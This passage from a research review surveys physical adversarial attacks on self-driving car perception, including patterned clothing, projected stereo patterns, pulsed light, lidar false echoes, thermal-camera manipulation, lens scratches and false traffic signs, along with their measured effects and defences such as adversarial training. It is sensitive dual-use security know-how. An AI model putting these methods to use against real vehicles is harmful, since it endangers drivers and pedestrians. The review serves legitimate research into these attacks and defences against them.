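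More recent studies often test whether the car does anything wrong as a result. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to make a simulated car stop for pedestrians as if they were stop signs. They used YOLOv5, a common detector, to compute a pattern, then hid it in a picture of a red camellia on the pedestrians' T-shirts. They targeted SimLingo, a driving system that uses a language model to interpret camera images, because it was the only one of 27 available systems that behaved properly at real stop signs.

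A single pedestrian, standing or walking, never stopped the car in ten runs. Neither did two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half of the pattern. When the two walked alongside the car and kept the pattern in view, the car stopped in five of ten runs, but it also stopped in three of ten when they wore the plain camellia and in one of ten when they wore ordinary T-shirts. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as that between five and three about 65 percent of the time.

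The pattern fooled YOLOv5, the detector it was developed on, in 33 percent of test images, against less than 1 percent for the plain flower. On SimLingo, however, the plain flower did better by one measure. With two walking pedestrians, the system reported about 26 stop signs for every pedestrian when they wore the flower and 14 when they wore the pattern. Much of the effect may therefore come from a large red shape that stays in view, and more varied training data could plausibly correct that. Two people in floral T-shirts keeping pace with a car would probably look odd to bystanders but not alarm them.

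### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

A stereo camera works out distance from disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the left and right images. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the gap between the two lenses and $d$ the disparity, the distance is

$$D = \frac{fB}{d}$$

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, the back of a car 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. This shift is called the disparity, and the software uses it to calculate distance. If the back of the car has a repeating pattern, the software may match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other. A disparity four pixels too small puts the car 19 metres away, while one four pixels too large puts it at about 7 metres. The errors differ in size because distance is inversely proportional to disparity.

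Bhupathiraju and colleagues caused such errors without needing machine learning. They fooled the two conventional matching algorithms, three learned models, a system that combines stereo images with lidar, and two popular commercial cameras. With one of these cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. A car at 30 miles per hour needs about 15 metres to brake hard, so overestimating the distance to an obstacle by 20 metres could leave it too little room to stop.

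They also tested the opposite error, in which an obstacle seems too close. According to the University of Florida, the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made part of it appear closer than it was. Projecting the pattern for half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. Half a second is ten images at 20 images a second, and Apollo's tracker needs only four detections to add an object. In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h. Rampazzi points out that a sudden stop endangers whoever is driving behind.

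The pattern need not cover much of the scene, and although people can see it, stripes and checks are common enough that few would take them for an attack. In an earlier study, *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that simply repeating a computed texture misled stereo models in digital tests but worked poorly in physical ones. Bhupathiraju and colleagues may have had more success because they exploited the way all real cameras sample a scene, whereas a texture computed for a particular model has to still work when printed and seen from a distance.

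The best existing defences that Bhupathiraju and colleagues tried were ineffective. Their own defence detects and suppresses suspicious depths using the similarity scores that stereo software computes when it compares a small area of one image with possible matches in the other. A distinctive feature, such as a number plate, has one match that scores much better than the rest, whereas a row of stripes has several that score almost equally well. Implementing the defence required changes to the conventional algorithms' matching software and to the learned models themselves. The team tested it in simulation and on a real vehicle.

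After suppressing a wrong distance, a car that relies on stereo cameras would still have to get the right one from another source or slow down. An attacker who knows about the scores might also look for a pattern that produces a single convincing but wrong match.

### Pulsed light, false echoes and heat

Many car cameras handle low sun and tunnel entrances by taking several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merging them into one high-dynamic-range image. The short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and the long ones in dark areas, provided the light stays steady between them. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used pulsed light to brighten some exposures more than others, which could make the merged image darker than it would have been without the pulses.

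Results varied greatly among the eight camera systems tested. Pulsed light made half of an iPhone's frames and a third of a home security camera's frames at least 80 percent darker than steady light of similar brightness did. Some other cameras only produced brighter images. More than a quarter of the frames from a camera that did not merge exposures also lost at least half their brightness, so merging cannot explain the whole effect.

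Domeke and colleagues then tested a parked car with OpenPilot, placing the lamp three metres in front of the camera. In 23 percent of frames, the area around a traffic cone became at least 50 percent darker. A pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot's screen had shown a blocked path when an object was ahead, but it showed no path under the pulsed light. The researchers did not observe what the detector or the controls were doing, and do not claim that either failed.

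In their simulations, daylight reduced the effect to less than 8 percent even at close range, and the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres. A car at 30 miles per hour covers that distance in three quarters of a second. Anyone standing nearby would also probably notice the lamp. The attack therefore seems to exploit a real weakness in cameras, but it looks like a fairly impractical way to cause a crash.

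They also tried a defence that discards any exposure inconsistent with the others before merging the rest. On synthetic night images, it caught the bad exposure in all 756 cases and cut the median brightness error from 60 percent to 13 percent. However, they corrupted only the longest of the three exposures, so two clean ones always remained. The unoptimised prototype took 109 milliseconds per image, while a camera that takes 20 images a second allows only 50 milliseconds for each.

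Flickering light can also make objects look different to a camera without changing how they look to people. Many cameras read an image one row at a time, so a light that flickers fast enough is on for some rows and off for others. In *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign*, Guo, Wu and colleagues used this to put stripes across a sign in the camera's image and mislead the software that reads it. People see no stripes because their eyes average out the flicker. Infrared laser light is also invisible to people, but some car cameras can detect it because they lack a filter to block it.

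Lidar is vulnerable to false echoes. It calculates distance from a pulse's return time $t$ as $D = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. A false pulse that arrives ten nanoseconds before the real echo puts a point 1.5 metres too close. With enough control over such pulses, an attacker can make a fake obstacle appear or hide a real one. A driver would not see the pulses, because automotive lidar uses infrared light. Aiming at a sensor on a moving car is difficult, though, and for years researchers had shown such attacks only in laboratories or on cars moving at up to about 5 km/h.

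Adding a camera does not always expose false lidar points. A single camera gives the direction of the car ahead but measures its distance poorly, so a few false points farther along the same line of sight still match the image. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, such points can shift the apparent position of a nearby car by several metres. Miroslav Pajic, a Duke University engineer who worked on this attack, warns that by the time the system detects the error, only an aggressive manoeuvre could avoid a collision.

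Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they are useful for finding pedestrians in darkness or fog. *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in how these cameras turn heat into an image. One is that a hot object can reduce the contrast in the rest of the scene. The sensor distinguishes thousands of levels of heat, but the image usually has only 256 shades of grey. If the camera spreads those shades evenly over a scene that spans 40 degrees, a pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the street differs from it by 64 shades. If something hot stretches the span to 200 degrees, the difference shrinks to about 13 shades, and the pedestrian fades into the background.

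Thermal cameras normally avoid this problem by giving more shades to common temperatures. In scenes with strong temperature contrasts, however, the usual method spreads the shades more evenly, so a hot object can still cause it. The other two weaknesses, in the lens assembly and in the camera's regular recalibration, can make people appear who are not there. With the recalibration weakness, they can appear minutes after the heat source has gone.

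The contrast weakness in thermal cameras cut the accuracy of pedestrian detection by as much as 50 percent on recorded images. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, detectors missed pedestrians up to 100 percent of the time, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91 percent of the time. The attacker needs to know how the camera processes its signal, which manuals often describe, but does not need access to the car. People cannot see the heat radiation and can feel it only within about a metre. Heat sources already in the street can cause these errors too, so thermal cameras have a safety problem even without attackers. Changes to the signal processing reduced the drop in accuracy from 50 percent to 4 percent.

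### Scratched lenses and electrical interference

Attacks on the sensor itself require access to the car, but the attacker can then leave. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied small scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover. When a bright light such as another car's headlamp hits the scratch, a streak appears in the image. Software that estimates distance from a single camera then misjudges how far away the other car is.

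A single image does not determine distance, so software that estimates depth from one relies on cues learned from examples, including outlines, shading and where an object meets the ground. The streak that a scratch leaves in the image disturbs these cues. Researchers simulated scratches in recordings from real roads, which made vehicles appear up to 32 percent closer or 36 percent farther away. At those extremes, a car 30 metres ahead would seem to be about 20 or 41 metres away. In physical tests, scratched glass and acrylic covers also caused depth errors well beyond the normal variation.

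A mechanic who noticed such a scratch would most likely assume gravel had caused it. A sticker on the lens, which earlier researchers tried, is much easier to recognise as tampering. A scratched lens affects only one car, whereas an altered sign can affect every car that passes it. But after one visit to a parked car, the scratch could cause errors whenever the light and viewing angle are right, for as long as the cover stays in place.

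Security Boulevard's *GhostShot* (2026) describes an attack that bypasses the lens, using electromagnetic interference to insert false images, in grey or colour, into what a camera records. The attack worked on 15 commercial cameras, and the resulting images misled both object detectors and people. A remote operator checking the camera feed might therefore be fooled too, although someone in the street would see nothing wrong. The cameras used CCD sensors, an older technology than the CMOS sensors in most car cameras, so the results may not apply to cars.

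### Which errors retraining can correct

Whether training can correct any of these errors depends on whether the recording still contains the right answer. Let $h(s)$ be what a sensor records of a scene $s$, and $f_\theta$ the model that interprets it. Suppose that two scenes $s_1$ and $s_2$, one with a pedestrian in the road and one without, give the same recording under attack. Then

$$h(s_1) = h(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f_\theta(h(s_1)) = f_\theta(h(s_2)) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

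Training changes only $\theta$, so the model will be wrong about one of the scenes no matter how long its developers train it. Suppose that pulsed light blacks out the image and that a pedestrian is in the road one time in ten. A model trained to be right as often as possible will learn to output "clear", which is correct 90 percent of the time but misses every pedestrian.

A stop sign with an adversarial patch is different, because the word STOP is still in the image. With another setting of $\theta$, the model may classify the sign correctly, and adversarial training searches for that setting. The same applies to the camellia T-shirts.

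This distinction does not match the four places in the table. The stereo attack puts a pattern on an object's surface, as a sticker does, but it makes the measurement itself ambiguous. A scratched lens damages the sensor, but the streak may hide very little of the scene, and most of the error comes from how the depth model interprets the streak. Training on images with streaks might well help, and such images are easy to collect because lenses get scratched in normal use.

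Many attacks also destroy only part of the information. In the stereo case, the correct match is still among the candidates, and the car's apparent size is a clue to its distance. A learned model could in principle use that clue, although the three that Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested did not use it well enough to resist the attack. In the thermal case, the raw signal presumably still distinguished the pedestrian from the street after the grey image had lost most of the difference, which would explain why changing the processing recovered so much accuracy. Retraining the detector on those grey images could hardly have recovered as much.

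If a sensor has lost the information, a model can at best learn to detect the loss, as in the update that Tesla began for glare. Engineers can also change the hardware to prevent the loss. Domeke and colleagues do not expect their attack to transfer directly to cameras that capture bright and dark areas simultaneously, because these have no gap between exposures that an attacker could exploit with a pulse.

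### Evidence of malicious use

Researchers carried out all of these attacks on equipment or simulations they controlled. Khan and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed used recorded data or simulation, and that only a minority included physical tests. Neither kind of study shows how often anyone attacks cars in traffic.

People use adversarial patterns outside research, though against targets other than self-driving cars. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes Bill Swearingen, a security researcher who designs clothing and car wraps to confuse surveillance cameras. A driverless car might also misread one of these wraps on the road. That would count as distribution shift rather than an attack, because the person who bought the wrap only wanted to avoid surveillance.

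People have also deliberately interfered with driverless taxis, but by much cruder methods. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which then stopped and stayed where they were. The cars may have perceived the cones correctly, in which case this was not a physical attack in the sense used here. But the incident suggests that someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi has little reason to compute an adversarial pattern.

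Pajic sees little risk that anyone will take the trouble to set up lasers to trick individual cars on a highway. He worries more about military vehicles, which are far more valuable targets. His view seems reasonable for attacks that require equipment and careful aim, but it offers less reassurance about printed patterns, which keep working after the attacker leaves.

Crash reports would be a poor way to find the subtler attacks, because a scratch looks like wear and light leaves no trace once the lamp is off. To recognise a pulsed-light attack, an investigator would want to compare the separate exposures, but commercial cameras generally output only the merged image.

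## When a fooled model becomes a dangerous car

A car may still stop at the line even if its detector misses the stop sign in most images. Researchers therefore measure attack success at two levels. Model-level attack success is how often an attack fools the model on single images. System-level attack success is how often it changes what the whole vehicle system reports or does, such as whether the car crosses the stop line. For years, most studies of patches reported only the model-level figure, which can overstate or understate the danger.

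### What an average over images leaves out

In a 2023 study, Wang and colleagues printed stop signs altered by three published attacks, each designed to hide the sign from a detector. They measured how often four detectors missed the signs at distances from 4 to 45 metres, then used those rates to simulate a car with a tracker, Apollo's planner and ordinary speed and steering controls. The best attack had a model-level success rate of 71.2 percent, but no attack made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

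The 71.2 percent is an average over nine bands of distance. The detector, YOLO v2, could not find even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, so five of the nine bands counted as almost complete successes although there was no detection for the patch to prevent. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. The patch did harm only within 10 metres, where it caused misses in 10 percent of images, rising to 42 percent in the last band. A car doing 25 mph needs about 10 metres to stop under hard braking, so it should already be braking when the patch starts to cause misses.

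Missing a stop sign matters most between the point where the detector can first see it and the point where the car has to brake. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks for that stretch of road, their success against the detector alone rose by only about a third, but the simulated car now ran the stop sign in about 70 percent of trials. With YOLO v5, the car ran the sign in one trial out of ten at 25 mph and in all ten at 35 mph. A faster car has to start braking farther away, where the sign is smaller in the image and easier to hide.

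The results were worse for pedestrians. A T-shirt pattern reused unchanged from an earlier study led to collisions in about 47 percent of simulated runs. With YOLO v5, there were no collisions at 25 mph, but there were collisions in six in ten runs at 35 mph. However, the simulated car relied on its camera to find people, and lidar would normally register a person regardless of the pattern on the T-shirt.

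### Published attacks on four cars

Simulations leave open whether attacks built on research models work on cars that people can buy. In a later study, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, including one that recognised both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack.

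Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks already shown to transfer between models in physical tests. None of the original teams had released its code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks. Their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the models they were designed for. They built each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, without any knowledge of the software in the cars. That gave six patterns for each function and 30 combinations in all. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

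All the cars recognised every clean sign. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect on any pass, and the other two worked on every pass. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent for transfer between research models in the original papers. Both successful attacks fooled the stop sign function of the same car, and neither worked on that car's speed limit function.

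The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. One of the two successes came from an attack that had transferred only 18.9 percent of the time in its own paper. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8 percent, failed in all ten of its combinations, although its designers had reported fooling a commercial car with it.

Three passes are too few to show that any single combination resists the attack. An attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. But 84 failed attacks in 90 passes rule out a general success rate near 51.6 percent for these functions. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

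### Remembered signs

While looking for the reason, Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. They displayed the speed limit when they passed the sign's location, or kept showing the stop sign until they had passed it. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker drops an object at most three seconds after it disappears from view.

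Memory of this kind makes a sign hard to hide. If the car registers the sign even once on its approach, the attack has failed, so the attack must succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory. A false sign has to succeed at only one of them. Suppose that there are $m$ such moments, that they are independent, and that at moment $i$ a hiding attack works with probability $p_i$ and a false sign with probability $q_i$. Then

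$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{false}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - q_i)$$

Over 20 moments, an attack with a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign at each moment has only a 12 percent chance ($0.9^{20}$) of succeeding overall, because it must work every time. A false sign needs to work only once, so a 10 percent chance at each moment gives it an 88 percent chance overall. Ranking the two attacks by their model-level success rates would therefore put the less dangerous one first.

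The number of moments, $m$, depends on the time $t$ for which the car must detect a sign before memorising it. If the car can detect the sign from a distance $d$ and travels at speed $v$, then $m = d/(vt)$. At 30 mph and 30 metres, $m$ is about 2 if memorising takes one second and about 45 if a single image is enough. The tests showed that one second is enough, but they did not find the minimum time.

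Real images are not independent either, because successive images show the same patch in nearly the same light from nearly the same angle. A pattern that fools the detector in one image will probably fool it in the next. This makes it easier to hide a real sign from the detector but harder to make it report a false one. The table shows how much this can change the result for 20 images, with a hiding rate of 90 percent and a false-sign rate of 10 percent per image.

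| How the 20 images behave | Detections needed | Sign stays hidden | False sign registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | One | 12% | 88% |
| Five independent groups of four identical results | One | 59% | 41% |
| All succeed or fail together | One | 90% | 10% |
| All independent | Four in a row | Over 99% | About 0.15% |

The last row uses the four-detection rule of Apollo's tracker. With independent images, that rule almost eliminates false signs, but it also lets a hiding attack succeed even if the car occasionally detects the sign. If the results come in groups of four, a single group of detections satisfies the rule and the chances return to 59 and 41 percent. False signs therefore have an advantage over hidden ones when a car registers a sign after only a few detections, but the size of that advantage depends on details that manufacturers do not publish. Whatever the correlation,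 if the car needs only one detection, a hiding attack's overall chance of success cannot exceed its chance at its weakest moment.

Wang and colleagues used formulas of this kind to re-score the three hiding attacks against research models, averaging over a range of speeds and memorising times. Even when the attacker knew the target model, one attack's success rate fell from 56.8 percent to 6.6 percent and another's from 47.5 to 5.2, though the most effective attack's was still 45.1. When the attacks were transferred to six other detectors, the average fell from 39.1 percent to 12.6. They also compared a hiding attack and a false-sign attack designed by the same team, and estimated success rates after transfer of 12.4 percent for hiding and 64.2 percent for the false sign.

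Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. All six patterns failed on the one car that did not retain signs, and the car that two attacks fooled did retain them. Differences between the research models and the cars' own models probably account for much of the rest.

### The case for not worrying

Researchers began to doubt that physical attacks would work soon after the first ones appeared. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, and that a pattern computed for one view will fail in most others. The car could then identify the sign correctly by taking a majority vote over recent images.

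Researchers printed altered stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to stand in for a full-size sign several metres away. At the closer distance, the most effective attack cut detections to 45 percent of the rate for clean signs. At the greater distance, detections were at 96 percent of the clean rate, so the attack had almost stopped working. The researchers also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely got the sign wrong. In one case, it misclassified the sign as a sports ball in two frames before identifying it correctly again.

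The experiment was weaker evidence than the paper's title suggested. At a metre and a half the detector found only 28 percent of the clean signs, so an attack had few detections to prevent, and the car recorded just two images a second. The patterns were not designed to work at different distances. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their method might be producing weak attacks, and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints. Within months, three of the four had made physical objects that did fool detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported that these objects fooled two standard detectors, but only with large alterations.

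Later sceptics have had better evidence. In *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built a test from 14,651 signs in real street photographs. They worked out each sign's angle and lighting so that software could draw a patch on it as a camera would have recorded it, and checked the method against photographs of real patches. They assumed an attacker who knew the detector but had to use one pattern for all signs of a given type.

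With a 10-inch-square patch on the signs, the share that three undefended detectors missed or misread rose by 11 to 18 percentage points. Attacks looked far stronger on the usual synthetic tests, which paste one clean drawing of a sign onto various backgrounds. In a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 sign shapes, the 10-inch patch succeeded against one detector on 89 percent of synthetic signs and 39 percent of real ones. Ignoring the lighting contributed more to this exaggeration than ignoring the sign's angle.

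REAP supports the sceptics more on small patches than on large ones. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches, about the size used in some well-known earlier attacks, made the undefended detectors fail on between 50 and 73 percent of signs. Patches that large cover much of a stop sign, and a passer-by would notice them, but people also notice graffiti and mostly leave it in place. REAP's percentages can't be used in the memory formula, because they are averages over thousands of different signs. A patch that fails on most signs could still hide one particular sign until the car reaches the junction.

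### Patches that transfer

If attacks mostly fail on commercial cars because they do not transfer, better transfer would weaken the sceptics' case. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present AdvAD, an attack computed against two detectors at once to exploit weaknesses they share. They then tested it on SSD, a detector not used in the design. On a standard set of everyday photographs, SSD's accuracy score was 57 percent when a plain grey patch covered part of each object, 37 percent with the best earlier attack, and 32 percent with AdvAD.

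This model-level result is a modest gain over earlier attacks. Zhu and colleagues also placed the patches on simulated trucks and photographed printed ones indoors and outdoors, where the detectors missed or misplaced objects. They show example images from these physical tests but give no success rates. They did not test a commercial car or follow the errors through a tracker and planner. AdvAD shows that a patch can work on more than one model, but it does not change the finding of 28 failures in 30.

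False signs pose the stronger challenge. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that a detector mistakes for traffic signs but most people do not. They drove two cars from leading brands past pictures meant to register as a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97 percent of passes. An observer in the back seat watched the display, so the result does not show that either car slowed down.

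In a simulator, a false stop sign designed by Ma and colleagues halted the car in all ten runs, while three older kinds of false sign never did. The detector recognised the new sign from as far as 30 metres away, but a typical older one only from about 15. A single detection is therefore enough to put a false sign on a display, but affecting the driving requires detection early enough for the car to respond. The picture was an imperfect disguise, since 21 percent of 121 people thought it contained a real stop sign and only 41 percent thought it likely to appear in daily life.

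On present evidence, the sceptics are mostly right about hidden signs on commercial cars but wrong about false ones. If a car keeps detected signs in memory, a defence against a hiding attack needs to restore only one detection, while a defence against false signs has to work every time.

### From a wrong object list to the brakes

An error in the perception system's list of objects can cause a crash, needless braking or no change in driving, depending on how the planner responds. Simulations in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) produced all three outcomes. The attack falsified data shared between cars and was not physical, but a planner would respond the same way to a similar error from a camera.

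In one run, a false report of a vehicle cutting in made the car brake to 18 km/h. In two others, the attack hid a vehicle blocking the lane, and the car hit it at 12 to 13 km/h. But when the false vehicle seemed to cut in farther ahead, the planner did not treat it as a close obstacle and the car kept its speed. One attempt to hide a blocking vehicle also failed, because the attack altered only every other frame, so the vehicle could reappear in the frames between.

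The outcome often depends on whether the false information persists. When Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues simulated one pedestrian wearing the camellia T-shirt, the number of stop signs the driving system reported rose from about 10 per run to 18, but the car never stopped. It did stop when they enlarged the pedestrian until the pattern was as big as a real sign. The projected pattern needed only half a second to trigger emergency braking through a stereo camera, but a planner has fewer options when an obstacle is directly ahead than when a sign is at the roadside.

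Errors that grow smoothly can be worse than sudden ones because they look like real motion, so a tracker that discards isolated mistakes can miss them. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern on another vehicle that looks different from different angles. As the simulated car drew closer, its software misplaced the vehicle by 0.31, then 0.63, then 0.91 metres. The software interpreted this shift as the vehicle moving into the car's path, and the car braked hard.

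End-to-end systems may lack a separate tracker to filter errors. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a small screen showing a changing pattern steered a physical test vehicle left, straight or right throughout each drive, although the vehicle had been set to go straight. This is the clearest exception to the view that the effects of attacks fade before they reach the controls, but the test vehicle was much simpler than a road car.

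Results for other end-to-end planners are mixed. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports a patch that succeeded against all four planners tested on one recorded drive. Over a larger set of drives, the patch raised one planner's collision rate by less than four percentage points. On the single drive, a patch with a random texture also had a 100 percent success rate against one planner, but that planner's collision rate did not change. Even a measure taken after planning can mislead if it counts a changed path as dangerous.

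Counting only one type of accident can also mislead. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that reason in words before they act, and found that the effect on safety differed by model and by type of incident. Some types became rarer under attack, because a car that has already had one kind of incident may never reach the place where it would have had another. A useful test has to let the car keep driving after the error and record everything that follows, and a test standard would have to require this.

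### What tests of driver assistance leave open

None of this measures the risk to a driverless taxi. The four cars that Wang and colleagues tested appear to recognise signs by camera alone. The researchers checked websites and manuals for 13 brands that offer the function and found no mention of any other source for 12 of them, including all those tested. The test signs stood on a car park roof, so no map could have listed them. The researchers ran the tests in bright sun, at walking pace or slightly faster, and recorded what the cars displayed to a driver.

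A driverless car with a map should be harder to fool by hiding a permanent stop sign, because the map still shows the sign when the camera misses it. But the car must also obey temporary signs put up by road crews, so it can't ignore every sign that is missing from its map. If it relies on its camera to detect those, someone could fool it with a false sign, although the planner ought to flag a 5 km/h limit on a fast road as implausible.

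A driver who sees "5 km/h" on the dashboard of an ordinary car will probably ignore it, but a driverless car has to decide for itself how to respond, and a needless stop in fast traffic can cause a rear-end collision. A fleet usually runs the same software in many cars, so a pattern that fools one of them is likely to fool the others. But the attacker would have to develop the pattern without access to the software, and most hiding attacks on commercial cars failed under that condition.

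The 6.67 percent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for driverless cars. A direct test would expose a driverless car to patched and false signs on a closed track at normal speeds, with the real sign on the car's map in some runs and missing from it in others.

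## Adversarial training and how far it carries over to new attacks

In adversarial training, developers search for image changes that fool the model, as an attacker would, and train the model on the altered images. This usually makes the model much better at resisting the attacks used in training. A real attacker can choose a different pattern, so the method's value depends on how far that resistance carries over to new attacks. Some of the most relevant driving studies did not test this.

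### One round of training

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. Adversarial training minimises the worst-case error instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the same as in the earlier formula for worst-case error, with $\delta$ for a change to the pixels and $\Delta$ for the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most (the maximum inside the brackets), while the developer chooses parameters that keep the average loss low on those worst-case images (the minimum outside).

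Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it in small steps. Suppose a picture of a stop sign has colour values between 0 and 255, and $\Delta$ allows each value to change by up to 4. The algorithm first works out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss. It moves every value by 1 in that direction, runs the network again and repeats, cutting any total change larger than 4 back to 4. After seven such steps, the sign looks the same to a person, but the detector may no longer find it. The algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the altered picture, which is still labelled "stop sign", and moves on to the next picture. Each change in the parameters also changes which alterations increase the loss most, so the algorithm has to repeat the search throughout training.

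Such small changes can do harm because there are so many of them. A very simple model might multiply each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and add up the results. An image of 416 by 416 pixels has 519,168 colour values. Shifting each by 4/255 in the harmful direction changes the total by about 8.1, while random shifts of the same size typically change it by about 0.01. A patch can have the same effect by changing fewer values by larger amounts. If it covers 2 percent of the image and shifts each value there by 0.8 in the harmful direction, the total changes by about 8.3.

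### Which changes the training permits

A model learns to resist the changes in $\Delta$ and not necessarily any others. Most research on adversarial training permits a small change to every pixel, whereas a patch makes a large change to a few of them:

$$\Delta_{\text{small}} = \{\delta : |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\} \qquad \Delta_{\text{patch}} = \{\delta : \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \text{ outside } M\}$$

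Here $\delta_i$ is the change to colour value $i$, $\epsilon$ is the limit on each change, and $M$ is the area under the patch. If $\epsilon$ is 4 out of 255, black ink on a white letter can change a colour value by about fifty times the limit. Training only on $\Delta_{\text{small}}$ therefore includes nothing like a sticker.

Raising $\epsilon$ enough to allow stickers does not work. At 128, the attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could distinguish a stop sign from an empty road. Training fails well before that point. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found that with $\epsilon$ at 32, their classifier misread more than 90 percent of unaltered road signs. At lower values of $\epsilon$, most of their classifiers did little better than an undefended model against the stop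 sign stickers designed by Eykholt's team. Even the best was right less than half the time against the stronger versions of the attack.

The same models resisted small pixel changes far better, so the training had worked, but against the wrong kind of change. Wu and colleagues then let the training algorithm place a rectangle with any contents anywhere in the picture. These models resisted both the stickers and a pattern printed on spectacle frames to fool face recognition significantly better, although neither is a plain rectangle. The result was encouraging, but the researchers drew the stickers digitally, and the models only had to name the sign or face in a picture, whereas a detector must also find each object in a busy street.

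### Mixed attacks in OpenPilot

Chen and colleagues compared adversarial training with other defences on two driving tasks. OpenPilot's model estimated the distance to the car ahead, and YOLOv8 detected stop signs. They altered the recorded video and photographs only digitally, so the results do not show how well the defences would handle printed patterns.

The FGSM attack changes the pixels in a single step, while Auto-PGD takes many steps and adjusts their size as it goes. RP2 is the sticker method from Eykholt's team, and CAP-Attack alters a patch on the car ahead from frame to frame. Chen and colleagues retrained the models on one kind of alteration at a time, including random noise, and then on an equal mix of four kinds. In the table, a negative distance error means that the estimated distance to the car ahead was too short.

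| Defence | Distance error at 0–20 m, Auto-PGD | Distance error at 60–80 m, Auto-PGD | Sign mAP50, FGSM | Sign mAP50, RP2 | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 72.65% | 88.97% | None |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | 85.49% | 89.54% | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | 75.58% | 87.39% | About 20 ms |
| Fewer colour levels | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | 74.04% | 88.97% | About 20 ms |
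| Diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 97.81% | 93.74% | 1–2 s |
| Mixed adversarial training | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | 88.63% | 81.95% | None |

Mixed training cut the average error within 20 metres from 34.45 to 5.84 metres, but an error of nearly 6 metres is still significant when a car needs about 15 metres to stop under hard braking from 30 miles per hour. The typical error may be larger than these averages because negative errors cancel out positive ones.

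Much of the gain may not depend on adversarial examples. Under the same attack, the model trained only on random noise had an error of 7.43 metres, compared with 16.83 metres for the model trained on FGSM. Noise may simply be good training for this task. But the researchers appear to have computed each attack once, against the original model, and reused it against the retrained ones. An attack fitted to the old parameters might lose most of its effect after any retraining, just as the borrowed stop sign pattern failed on a second copy of Faster R-CNN. Recomputing the attacks against each retrained model would show which explanation is right.

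Under random noise, the mixed model put cars 60 to 80 metres away 43.04 metres too close on average, whereas the undefended model was off by 0.14 metres. A car relying on that estimate could brake hard for traffic that was still far ahead. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training improved estimates at close range but worsened distant ones, but the rest of their results do not fit that explanation well. At the same distance, the mixed model did better than the undefended one under all three computed attacks, and under noise its error at 40 to 60 metres was only 2 centimetres. The experiment needs repeating before anyone draws a general lesson from a single outlier, but a developer would have to find the cause before putting such a model in a car.

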